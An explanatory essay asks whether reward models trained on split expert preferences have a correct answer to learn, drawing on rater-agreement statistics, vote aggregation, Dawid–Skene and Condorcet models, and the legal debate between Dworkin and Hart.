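# When expert raters disagree, is there a correct answer for reward models to learn?

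## How expert judgments become a reward model, and what a court can be compared with

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers. To train one, developers have people compare two answers to the same question and record which is better, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the recorded choices are called preference data. In medicine and law, the people comparing answers are often expert raters (doctors or lawyers judging answers in their own field), and they often disagree.

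Courts also face expert disagreement, and they have a much longer written record of it. Judges dissent, and a different panel of the same court might have decided a case the other way. Legal philosophers have argued for decades over whether a hard case, one on which competent and informed judges can disagree about what the law requires, has a correct answer. Anyone who trains a reward model faces a practical version of this problem, because the model has to learn something from the questions on which experts disagree.

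### From five votes to one score

Suppose a user tells a medical chatbot that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. Answer A lists possible causes, from depression and diabetes to a brain tumor, and tells the user to see a doctor at once. Answer B reassures the user, asks about sleep, and suggests seeing a doctor if the trouble lasts. Of five physicians who compare the answers, three choose A and two choose B. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to show how raters who prioritize accuracy, referral to experts and the patient's peace of mind differently will prefer different answers. The paper borrows the legal term "discretion" for the freedom that instructions leave a rater to choose.

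Splits like this are common. In the human evaluation for *MedSonor* (2026), a medical model that works with audio, six physicians judged the same 18 pairs of answers. On average, two physicians made the same choice 59.6% of the time, and all six agreed on only four pairs. Agreement was higher in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where physicians compared how chatbots answered real clinical questions. It ranged from 74.1% to 76.9%, depending on the criterion.

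The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how such votes were used in the recipe that was standard around the release of ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model on about 10,000 example answers so that it responds to instructions. They then train a reward model on human comparisons of answers to roughly 100,000 prompts. Finally, they train the language model on a similar number of prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with. Recipes in 2026 involve many more stages and rounds.

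Disagreement can be missed before any votes are counted if only one expert judges an item. Each *MedSonor* physician judged 120 comparisons, 102 of which no other physician judged, so there is no way to know whether a colleague would have disagreed on those.

Where several people do rate the same item, the next loss comes when developers combine the votes. The chipmaker NVIDIA's procedure is unusually well documented. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, dropped the item if those three still lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average of the three to a whole number. Items that came out at zero stayed in the published data, but the team left them out of reward-model training.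 With A as the first answer, some possible votes fare as follows:

| Ratings | Three that agree most | What reaches the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −1, +1, +2 | −2, −2, −1 | "A is better" |
| −2, −2, +1 | all three | nothing: the ratings lie too far apart |
| −1, −1, +1 | all three | nothing: the average rounds to a tie |

Votes for opposite answers are always at least two points apart, so three ratings that include both sides either fail the two-point limit or average to a tie. Every item used to train the reward model therefore has three votes for the same answer. The physicians' three-to-two split would either enter the training data as a unanimous preference or drop out.

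Wang and colleagues write that they used the filter because a large disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. The filter treats these two very different problems alike. Like NVIDIA, other developers filter out or downweight items with high disagreement, and reward models generally learn to predict the majority's choice, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. They say this standard practice assumes that when raters disagree, combining their votes recovers the true signal.

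The reward model itself usually takes the form of a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

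A majority label records "A chosen" whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two. Developers can preserve the split by keeping all five votes or by using a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. The best-fitting gap for the physicians' item is then about 0.4, which corresponds to 60%. But five physicians who each found the choice close could have produced that gap, and so could three who firmly preferred A and two who firmly preferred B. The final stage of training uses only the score, so it pushes the chatbot toward answers like A without taking the two physicians' objections into account.

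### Where there is no answer key

Developers can do without raters for some tasks, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. The textbook describes how training on such verifiable rewards became central to reasoning models. Human feedback matters most for tasks that a program can't check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which makes the question of what reward models should learn when raters disagree more important as AI improves.

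In legal work, an outside check on quality can be hard to find. Winning a case doesn't reliably show that a brief was good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favors its side. They collected 1,530 pairwise preferences from practicing attorneys on 30 legal tasks, along with 1,539 scores against rubrics (lists of set criteria). Pairwise preferences and rubric scores are the two main ways of supervising AI training where no automatic check exists. Neither can serve as a neutral test of the other, because each amounts to a definition of quality.

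To get around this, Yang and colleagues had an AI model write work products at three intended levels of quality and tested which method recovered the order. Preferences recovered it much better than rubrics did. This shows that lawyers' comparisons carry information about quality, at least when the differences in quality are built in deliberately. It doesn't settle what to do when lawyers disagree about which of two good answers is better.

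### What the agreement statistics measure

When there is no answer key, researchers measure how much raters agree with one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, which for more than two raters usually means the share of rater pairs that gave the same verdict. Five physicians make ten pairs. If three choose verdict A and two choose B, three pairs agree on A and one pair agrees on B, so agreement on that item is 40%. The other 60% is the inconsistency, the probability that two raters picked at random would decide the item differently.

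Percent agreement overstates how well raters agree when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two people who guess will then often match by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. One calls six abnormal, the other calls nine abnormal, and they agree on 17 of the 20, or 85%. If each had labeled traces at random while keeping to their own rate of "abnormal", they would still have agreed on about 52%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this chance agreement. The pair beat chance by 33 percentage points out of a possible 48, so their kappa is 33/48, or 0.69.

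Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic and works with any number of raters, with scores as well as categories, and with missing ratings. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two obstetricians, alpha is also about 0.69.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how studies compare. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from several language models were correct. They agreed 84.1% of the time, with an alpha of 0.598. Some of the models were usually wrong, so much of the raw agreement was easy to reach. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked clinical choices as promoting, violating or being neutral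 toward a value. They agreed only 59.0% of the time, but their alpha was 0.527, close to that of the first study. They had three labels to choose from, which makes chance agreement less likely, and the version of alpha used there counts a near miss as a partial disagreement.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement misleads when raters give nearly everything similar scores. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physician reviewers gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. They had rated nearly everything close to the top of a five-point scale, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values across studies for this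 sort of reason.

Some statistics also count a difference in severity, where one rater consistently scores higher or lower than another, as disagreement. One of the five obstetricians called 12 of the 20 traces abnormal, while another called only six abnormal. Even if the first had flagged all six of those, the two would have agreed on only 14 traces. Geijer and colleagues note that alpha does not separate this steady bias from random error.

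For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than the raters. Suppose one lawyer scores three memos 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 2, 4 and 6. The "consistency" version of the measure ignores the constant two-point gap and gives a perfect 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts the gap and gives 0.67. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the best and worst items, but a fixed passing mark requires absolute agreement. Pairwise comparison avoids most of the problem because a harsh rater is harsh to both answers.

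The agreement figure also depends on whether researchers compute it before or after filtering the ratings. Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted kappa of 0.89 for their preference data, which they credit partly to removing outlying ratings and high-disagreement items. Because the figure covers only the ratings they kept, it doesn't show how often the raters disagreed before filtering.

### How an appeal panel works

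The United States courts of appeals decide most cases in panels of three judges, drawn from the larger group of judges on a regional court called a circuit. No statute specifies how a circuit must choose the three. *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* (Kastellec, 2011) reports that each circuit uses a system that resembles random assignment, which helps stop litigants from shopping for a friendly judge. Two votes decide the case, and a judge who disagrees may publish a written dissent.

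In June 2007 a panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled, two to one, that the Bush administration could not indefinitely imprison a legal US resident it suspected of being an enemy combatant. President Clinton had appointed both judges in the majority, and President George W. Bush had appointed the dissenter. The circuit's judges were then evenly split between Democratic and Republican appointees, so Kastellec thinks it plausible that another panel would have ruled for the government. Two months later the full circuit voted to set the decision aside and rehear the case.

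A panel of judges is fairly similar to the five physicians. In both cases, qualified people examine the same material, apply a general standard that someone else wrote, and choose between outcomes, and the majority's choice becomes the result. The lottery makes court records especially useful as evidence, because when cases reach panels nearly at random, a persistent difference between the decisions of differently composed panels is unlikely to come from the cases themselves.

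Still, a judge's vote differs from a rater's in ways that affect any numerical comparison. Judges know how their colleagues intend to vote. Kastellec lists reasons a judge who disagrees may stay silent, including a norm of unanimity and the work of writing a dissent. The dissent rate, the share of panel decisions with at least one public vote against the result, can therefore understate how much judges disagree. Colleagues may also change a judge's vote, one form of what researchers call a panel effect. Raters who work separately, like the physicians in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, are not influenced by colleagues in this way.

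Courts and panels of raters also differ in what happens after the vote. A judge's dissent stays in print and can persuade a later court. Buyl and colleagues add that precedent builds up slowly, case by case, with time for review and correction, whereas raters' choices can affect millions of conversations as soon as developers release the trained model.

### Three readings of a split

The three-to-two vote on the tired user's question could mean at least three things. If the split is noise, one answer is better and some of the physicians made random mistakes. If it is indeterminacy, the standards they applied do not require either answer over the other. If it depends on the panel, the result reflects which five physicians happened to be asked, and five others with different training or priorities might reliably have chosen B.

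Philosophers of law have mainly debated the first two possibilities. Ronald Dworkin's right-answer thesis is that nearly every hard legal case has one correct answer, even if nobody can prove what it is. His opponents argue that the law sometimes doesn't determine an answer, so the judge has to choose.

The dispute depends on the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy. Uncertainty means not knowing the correct answer, and there may or may not be one. Indeterminacy means that the applicable standards don't single out one answer, so further knowledge wouldn't reveal it. If the physicians disagree about how often symptoms like the user's signal something urgent, they are uncertain, and records of similar patients could settle the question. Suppose instead that they agree on all the medicine but disagree about whether to frighten many healthy people in order to reach a few sick ones,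 and their only instructions are to be accurate and supportive. Then there may be no further information that would settle the question. A developer can also be uncertain about which of these situations a given item is in, and the vote doesn't show which. A soft label of 60% for A could mean that A has a 60% chance of being the correct answer, or that three of five physicians chose A when there was no correct answer.

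## The view that there is a correct answer and some raters miss it

When three physicians vote one way and two the other, either side can be mistaken only if the question has a correct answer. Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013), an American legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and New York University, argued for most of his career that legal questions nearly always have one.

Dworkin makes most of the argument in three works. The essay "Hard Cases" (1975) describes how an ideal judge would find the answer. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) replies to critics who say there may be none, and *A Matter of Principle* (1985) reprints a version of it as "Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?" *Law's Empire* (1986) presents the mature theory.

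### The murderer's inheritance

Dworkin returned several times to *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer* (2024) reproduces the opening of the court's opinion, which gives the facts. In 1880 Francis Palmer, a farm owner, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and nearly everything else to his grandson Elmer. Francis later remarried and showed some intention of changing the will. Elmer, sixteen and living with him, knew what was in the will. He poisoned Francis and then claimed the property.

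The will was valid in form, and no New York statute on wills kept a murderer from inheriting. In 1887 a lower appeal court ruled for Elmer. Landon, writing for that court in *Preston v. Palmer*, said the law let Elmer take the property although he had willfully murdered his grandfather. Two years later the highest court ruled against Elmer by five votes to two, reversing both the trial court and the lower appeal court. The Historical Society of the New York Courts, in *Riggs v. Palmer*, calls the dissent spirited.

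Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the farm. But he argued that the legislators could not have intended that result, and that all laws are subject to general maxims of the common law, including the maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. According to Legal Dictionary's *Riggs v. Palmer*, he argued that the statutes set out the circumstances in which a will can be revoked or altered, which implies that no others count. He also thought the criminal law had already punished Elmer enough.

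No judge needed more facts. They all knew that Elmer was a murderer and what the statutes said, and they disagreed about what followed.

Dworkin used the case to distinguish rules from principles. A rule settles any case it applies to. If the law requires two witnesses for a will, a will with one witness fails. A principle gives a judge a reason to decide one way, and other reasons can outweigh it. The law does sometimes let people profit from a wrong. For example, someone who trespasses on land openly for long enough can end up owning it. But Dworkin thought the judges in *Riggs* still had to take the principle against this into account, just as they had to take the statute into account.

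### How Hercules would decide it

Dworkin described what it means to weigh principles correctly by imagining a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman learning and patience and unlimited time. Hercules starts with the settled law, which consists of the constitution, the statutes and the earlier decisions. He then looks for a set of principles that would justify it, and tests each set in two ways.

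The test of fit measures how much of the settled law a person who held those principles would have enacted. Hercules may dismiss a few past decisions as mistakes, but a theory fails if it makes most of the law a mistake. The test of justification then selects, from the theories that fit, the one that is best as political morality, meaning the one that comes closest to capturing the rights people really have. Hercules decides the new case as that theory requires.

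*Law's Empire* compares judging with writing a chain novel, in which each author adds a chapter. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) explains that the new chapter has to fit the existing ones and make the whole novel as good as it can be. Its writer finds the idea attractive but wonders how useful it is.

Two theories of statutes compete in Elmer's case. Under the theory closer to Gray's, courts should apply the words as written, so that people who make wills can rely on them. Under the theory closer to Earl's, courts should read each statute as part of a body of law that already contains principles about wrongdoing. Both theories fit much of the law. Courts regularly enforce wills that seem unfair, but three years before *Riggs* the US Supreme Court had said that a murderer could not collect on his victim's life insurance. If fit doesn't decide between the theories, Hercules has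 to ask which gives the better account of what citizens owe one another. Dworkin thought Earl was right.

### Four premises and what critics say to them

Put as an argument, Dworkin's case for a right answer runs roughly like this:

1. Lawyers and judges argue as if even a hard case has an answer.
2. Principles bind judges as well as rules, so the law doesn't run out where the rules do.
3. In a legal system with as much settled law as the American or British one, the best case for one side will almost never exactly equal the best case for the other.
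4. The fact that nobody can prove an answer doesn't show that there isn't one.

Dworkin's test case is an invented statute that cancels "sacrilegious contracts." Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. The community is divided over whether that is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about it. Lawyers will still treat the contract as either valid or not valid, with no third category, such as an "inchoate" contract that a judge may choose whether to enforce. Philosophers call the assumption that a claim must be either true or false bivalence. *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2024) describes Dworkin's argument about bivalence as an important preliminary step but not the whole thesis.

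Critics reply that talking as if there is a correct answer doesn't prove that there is one. Astrologers also argue about which reading of a chart is correct. Judges have a motive to write as if the law compelled their decisions, because a losing party will accept "the law requires this" more readily than "I chose this." The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that ordinary moral language presupposes objective values, but that no such values exist.

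Dworkin answers with a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were a real person. They accept a claim about David if it explains what Dickens wrote better than its denial does. A skeptic tells them that when they disagree, no answer is better than another. Dworkin replies that if the skeptic joined the game, he too would find some arguments stronger than others, and would have no reason to give up those judgments when he stepped back. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the players have no reasons at all, but a weaker one to someone who thinks their reasons come from shared training and run out in the hardest cases. McNamee and Macedo offer a more modest defense. According to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, they treat the thesis as pragmatically useful and as the best account of how legal practice works.

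Raters' behavior gives this premise even less support. NVIDIA's raters used a scale without a zero, so they had to prefer one answer on every item. We can't tell from their votes whether they believed that one answer really was better.

Legal positivists hold that law exists only because of something people did, such as passing a statute or following a custom. In the simplest version of this view, if nobody had enacted or adopted the principle Earl relied on, it was not law until he used it. H. L. A. Hart, the most influential positivist of Dworkin's time, concluded that judges have discretion when the rules don't settle a case.

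In reply, Dworkin varies the rules of the Dickens game. If players may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, many questions about David have no answer. Very few are left open if players may also assert whatever best explains the text. Which game American or British judges play is a question of fact, and Dworkin thinks their practice is much closer to the second. *Riggs* supports that, at least for the five judges in the majority, but Gray's dissent shows that some judges wanted stricter rules.

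Developers write the raters' instructions, so they can choose which game the raters play and reduce the effect of vague wording. Dworkin points out that a court could read every vague statute as changing the law only in the cases it undisputedly covers. Tom's contract would then be valid, however vague "sacrilegious" is. Dworkin didn't recommend this rule, but it shows that a vague statute can still have a definite legal effect. Similarly, a developer who asks for "supportive" answers could tell physicians to mark an answer down only if it is plainly unsupportive.

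**Why ties should be rare.** Dickens never mentions David Copperfield's blood type, and nothing in the novel makes one type more likely than another, so the question has no answer even in the more generous game. Whether David had an affair with his school friend Steerforth can be answered, because much of his later conduct bears on it. Longer novels leave fewer questions open. Dworkin thought that a modern legal system contains so much material that a tie on fit would be "so rare as to be exotic," and that political morality would break most of the remaining ties.

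Mackie attacked this step in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977). Ties are rare when everything is weighed on one scale, but the considerations in a hard case may be incommensurable, which means that no common scale measures them. For example, the question of how much predictability for people who make wills is worth a given amount of justice toward a murder victim may have no exact answer. If so, neither side need outweigh the other, and the case is not a tie either.

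The difference shows up when one option improves slightly. Suppose a physician can't say whether the alarming answer A or the reassuring answer B is better for the tired user, and someone then fixes a clumsy sentence in A. If the two had been exactly tied, A would now be better, but the physician may well still be unable to choose. Grant (2014), in an Oxford thesis on judicial reasoning, argues that even a large improvement may not make one option uniquely correct. If so, judges could reasonably go either way in more cases than the idea of a near-tie suggests.

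Dworkin's reply depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain has a single scale and will hardly ever find a tie. Other theories derive people's rights from a basic right to equal concern and respect. Two lawyers may understand equal respect differently, and Dworkin finds it hard to see how a third could claim that neither understanding is better, rather than admit to being unsure which is. He grants that moral theory might contain some deeper kind of incommensurability, but he wants an argument for it. In later work he added that someone who finds the arguments inconclusive is entitled only to say "I don't know," because the claim that there is no answer needs its own reasons. He did accept that claim in some fields. For example, he thought that neither Picasso nor Beethoven was the greater artist and that they were not exactly equal.

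That later point is strong, and it applies to developers who treat every split vote as proof that an item is subjective. But it doesn't show that cases without an answer are rare. That claim requires a scale fine enough to rank one argument above the other in nearly all competing pairs, and Dworkin doesn't show that political morality provides one. His argument is weaker still when applied to raters' instructions. He concedes that two theories may fit equally well in an immature legal system with few settled rules, and a few pages of rating guidelines are more like such a system than like two centuries of American case law. Medical knowledge and professional ethics fill some of the gaps in the guidelines, which is one reason to expect more right answers in medicine than in, say, judging short stories.

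A question can have a correct answer that nobody can prove. Historians still disagree about whether Richard III had the princes in the Tower murdered, and they may never know, but he either did or didn't. Dworkin says the same about whether Tom's contract is valid. His opponents can accept the point about Richard and reject the comparison. A fact about the past makes one historian right, but lawyers can agree on every fact about the statute and the legislators and still disagree, and then it is unclear what could make one of them right.

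Dworkin thinks this objection assumes that the only facts are physical facts and facts about how people think and behave. If slavery is unjust, and would be unjust even if everyone approved of it, then there are other facts, and one of them might make a legal claim true. He doesn't try to prove that moral facts exist, but he argues that the Dickens scholars already rely on facts about which story hangs together better, which no laboratory experiment could demonstrate. So the objection does not prove in general that disputed questions lack answers. Whether a particular legal question has an answer still depends on whether moral arguments can be better or worse in the way Dworkin believes.

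It also matters how anyone can reach an answer that can't be proved. Dorf on Law's *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013) notes that Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, doesn't need to persuade other judges, since for Dworkin a right answer is right regardless of how many people believe it. The writer allows that this may be correct in theory but finds it "largely beside the point." A developer has the same difficulty, because it has five physicians to rate chatbot answers and no ideal judge.

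### Estimating a hidden answer from fallible raters

Statisticians have had a method for this situation since 1979, when A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In the paper's example, five anesthetists judged how fit 45 patients were for anesthesia. The model assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes, and that each rater has their own error rates, which can differ by label. For example, one physician might rarely call a dangerous answer safe but often call a safe one dangerous. The model also assumes that, among items with the same true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

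If the error rates are known, the votes on an item give the odds that A is the correct answer:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ correct} \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \text{ correct} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(A \text{ correct})}{P(B \text{ correct})} \times \prod_{j} \frac{P(\text{vote}_j \mid A \text{ correct})}{P(\text{vote}_j \mid B \text{ correct})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone votes, and each rater j multiplies them by one more fraction. Suppose the odds start even and all five physicians are right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Each vote for A multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. In a three-to-two split for A, two votes on each side cancel out, leaving odds of 7/3, so A is 70% likely to be correct. A four-to-one split would make it 93% likely, and a unanimous vote 99%. So even if the right-answer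 thesis holds, the 60% that a soft label records for a three-to-two split is not the probability that A is correct.

The result changes a lot when some raters are better than others. If the three physicians who chose A are right only 60% of the time and the two who chose B are right 90% of the time, the odds for A are 1.5³ divided by 9², or about 0.04, so the majority has about a 96% chance of being wrong.

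In practice nobody knows the error rates, so the method estimates them together with the labels. It starts with a guess, usually the majority vote on each item. It then calculates how often each rater departs from those provisional labels, uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. This requires raters who overlap on many items. The method would be of little use for the 102 comparisons that each *MedSonor* physician judged alone, and a filter like NVIDIA's removes the disagreements the method needs to estimate error rates.

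The model assumes that every item has a correct answer and can't test that assumption. In its basic form it has no category for an item without one, so it counts every disagreement as somebody's error. If physicians split on an item because their instructions leave the choice open, the model still selects a likely answer and lowers its accuracy estimates for the physicians who answered differently.

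### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, that explains why simple majority voting often works. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

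With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. For p = 0.7 that gives:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The same calculation for larger panels and other levels of accuracy gives the chance that the majority is right:

| Each rater's accuracy | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
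| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 15.4% |

In the bottom row, the theorem works in reverse, because when raters do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority wrong more often. Even physicians can beat chance overall but do worse than chance on the items that matter here. Suppose each of five physicians is right 90% of the time on routine items, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on the hard ones. Each is right 70% of the time overall. Taking the majority vote raises accuracy to 99% on the routine items but lowers it to 32% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy rises only to 72%, not to the 83.7% in the table.

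Independence matters just as much. If all five physicians learned from the same teacher and always vote alike, their five votes carry no more information than one. Partial dependence also limits a panel. Suppose a shared misconception leads every physician to the same wrong answer on 20% of items, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each is again right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is now right 78.7% of the time, and no panel of physicians who share the misconception, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time.

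Medicine has had misconceptions like that. Around 1980, most gastroenterologists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most of them. If a panel of specialists had judged chatbot answers about ulcers in 1980, they would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

### Why a right answer doesn't make disagreement noise

When raters' mistakes are random, they tend to cancel out, so a majority of reasonably accurate raters will usually find the right answer. But the right-answer thesis is only the claim that a correct answer exists. It can be true even if experts' mistakes are systematic or most experts are wrong.

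Dworkin's theory gives reasons to expect systematic mistakes. A judge's answer depends on a theory of what justifies the law as a whole, and a judge with the wrong theory will repeat the same mistake in case after case. Judges who learned that theory from the same teachers will make the same mistakes. The Australian legal journal Hearsay notes that even if there is a right answer, most judges may not reach it. A follower of Dworkin who thinks Earl was right about Elmer must also think that every judge on the lower appeal court was wrong in 1887, and that the same mistake about how to read statutes may have affected their other decisions.

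The physicians' vote could have the same structure. Suppose the three who chose the alarming answer A trained in emergency medicine, where everyone fears missing a brain tumor, and the two who chose B are family doctors. Suppose also that B is better, because answers like A send many healthy people for scans they don't need. There is then a correct answer, as Dworkin would say, but the split comes from the physicians' training rather than from noise. Another panel with the same mix would probably make the same mistake, and a panel with three family doctors and two emergency physicians would probably get it right.

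Dawid and Skene's method wouldn't detect the error either, because it estimates raters' accuracy from how well they agree with one another. For example, the three emergency physicians might always vote alike, while the two family doctors vote with them on 80% of items and together against them on the other 20%. Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates that the emergency physicians never err and that each family doctor errs 20% of the time. Those estimates reproduce the majority labels, so the method stops there. Adding more emergency physicians would make the wrong label look more certain. Only outside evidence, such as what happened to patients with the same symptoms, could show that the family doctors were right.

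## The view that some cases have no single correct answer

Outside evidence can't settle a question that the people who wrote the rules left open. The English legal positivist H. L. A. Hart thought that courts regularly face such questions and that judges then have to choose an answer. He argued this in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

### No vehicles in the park

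Suppose a town council forbids vehicles in the park. A car is plainly a vehicle, and the rule would be useless if people didn't agree on cases like that. Hart pointed to less clear cases, such as bicycles and roller skates, which have only some of a car's features. English usage doesn't settle whether they count as vehicles, so whoever applies the rule has to decide whether they resemble the plain cases closely enough in ways that matter. This decision is a choice, though Hart thought it need not be arbitrary, since a judge can give good reasons for it.

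Other writers have tested the rule on harder examples. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), which applies Hart's theory to instructions for AI systems, mentions an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, imagined someone wanting to set up a working army truck as a war memorial.

| In the park | Is it a "vehicle"? | Does the aim of peace and quiet count against it? |
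|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle | Doubtful | Hardly |
| Child's electric toy car | Doubtful | Slightly, but the council never weighed quiet against children's play |
| Ambulance on a call | Yes | Yes, but a life matters more |
| Truck as a memorial | Yes, in ordinary talk | No |

The bicycle and the toy car are in Hart's margin of doubt. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller largely accepted that such doubtful cases exist. But Fuller denied that words alone could establish a core of clear cases, and thought nobody could tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for.

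If that is right, a rule's purpose can also settle doubtful cases. A council that was worried about high-speed accidents has no reason to ban tricycles, even if they meet the dictionary definition of "vehicle". So doubt about whether a word applies doesn't show that the case has no correct answer.

Hart's toy car is a better example because the rule's purpose is incomplete too. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The council preferred quiet to motorcycles but never chose between quiet and the pleasure a child gets from a toy car, so a judge won't find the answer by studying the council's purpose more closely. Whoever decides the case has to weigh the two, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

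A more detailed rule would not solve this problem. The council could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but it would then have banned toy cars without considering them. In *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), Bix takes this to be Hart's main point, and reads his case for discretion as resting less on the nature of language than on a policy argument for leaving some matters open. Developers face the same choice. An instruction to prefer whichever answer recommends seeing a doctor would end the physicians' disagreement about the tired user, but it would also reward answers that send people to a doctor for a paper cut.

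Under some standards, nearly every real case is borderline. Hart's example is a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate." An extortionate rate is plainly unfair, and so is one too low to keep the business going. Hart denied that there was "one uniquely correct answer to be found" between these extremes and thought officials had to strike a reasonable compromise. An instruction to prefer the more helpful answer is more like "charge a fair rate" than like "no vehicles." Caputo likewise thinks rules become much harder to specify when they use abstractions such as helpfulness.

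### Four sources of indeterminacy

Suppose the guidelines ask whether an answer is concise. An answer of 100 words is concise and one of 3,000 words isn't, but if you cut the long answer one word at a time, no single deletion seems to make it concise. Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher, built a similar example in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) from a British statute against raves whose music causes "serious distress." He imagined a million organizers, each playing music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The first is guilty and the last is not, but no court could identify the first innocent one. Endicott thinks we should decline to assert either verdict for some of the cases in between.

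Dworkin described a strict rule for vague terms, under which an answer would count as concise only if it plainly is. Critics reply that "plainly concise" is also vague. Dworkin responded that if every statement is true, false or neither, as his opponents assume, then there is always a definite fact about whether "this answer is concise" is true. He admitted that a rater could still be unsure about that fact. But he thought this was a bigger problem for his opponents, who have to show that the answer really is neither concise nor not concise, and that the rater isn't just unsure which it is.

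Instructions can also conflict even when their wording is clear. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum, 1987) quotes an example from contract law by Duncan Kennedy, a leader of the critical legal studies movement. A promise to do more under an existing contract is unenforceable if the other party gives nothing in return. However, a judge can enforce it by finding that the parties implicitly canceled the old contract and made a new one. The two rules apply to almost the same facts. Similarly, guidelines might tell raters to respect users' choices and to protect users from harm. A user with diabetes asks for a plan for a three-day fast. One answer provides the plan with warnings, and the other declines and suggests something safer. If the developer hasn't ranked the two instructions, raters have to decide which one takes priority.

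A ranking doesn't help when raters have to balance incommensurable considerations, the problem Mackie raised. Two lawyers might agree that one memo covers more legal risks and the other is easier for the client to understand, but there may be no common scale for weighing coverage against clarity.

Finally, the guidelines may not cover a case. For example, if a user writes half in Spanish and half in English, and the two answers differ only in language, the guidelines may give no basis for choosing between them. Examples leave gaps too. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do likewise. The boy may wonder whether he must use the same hand, or put his hat under the seat. Preference data also consists of examples, and a label shows which answer won but not why. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judges, who may find that precedent supports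 several rules equally well, with AI models, which may have several plausible ways to extend their training to a new request.

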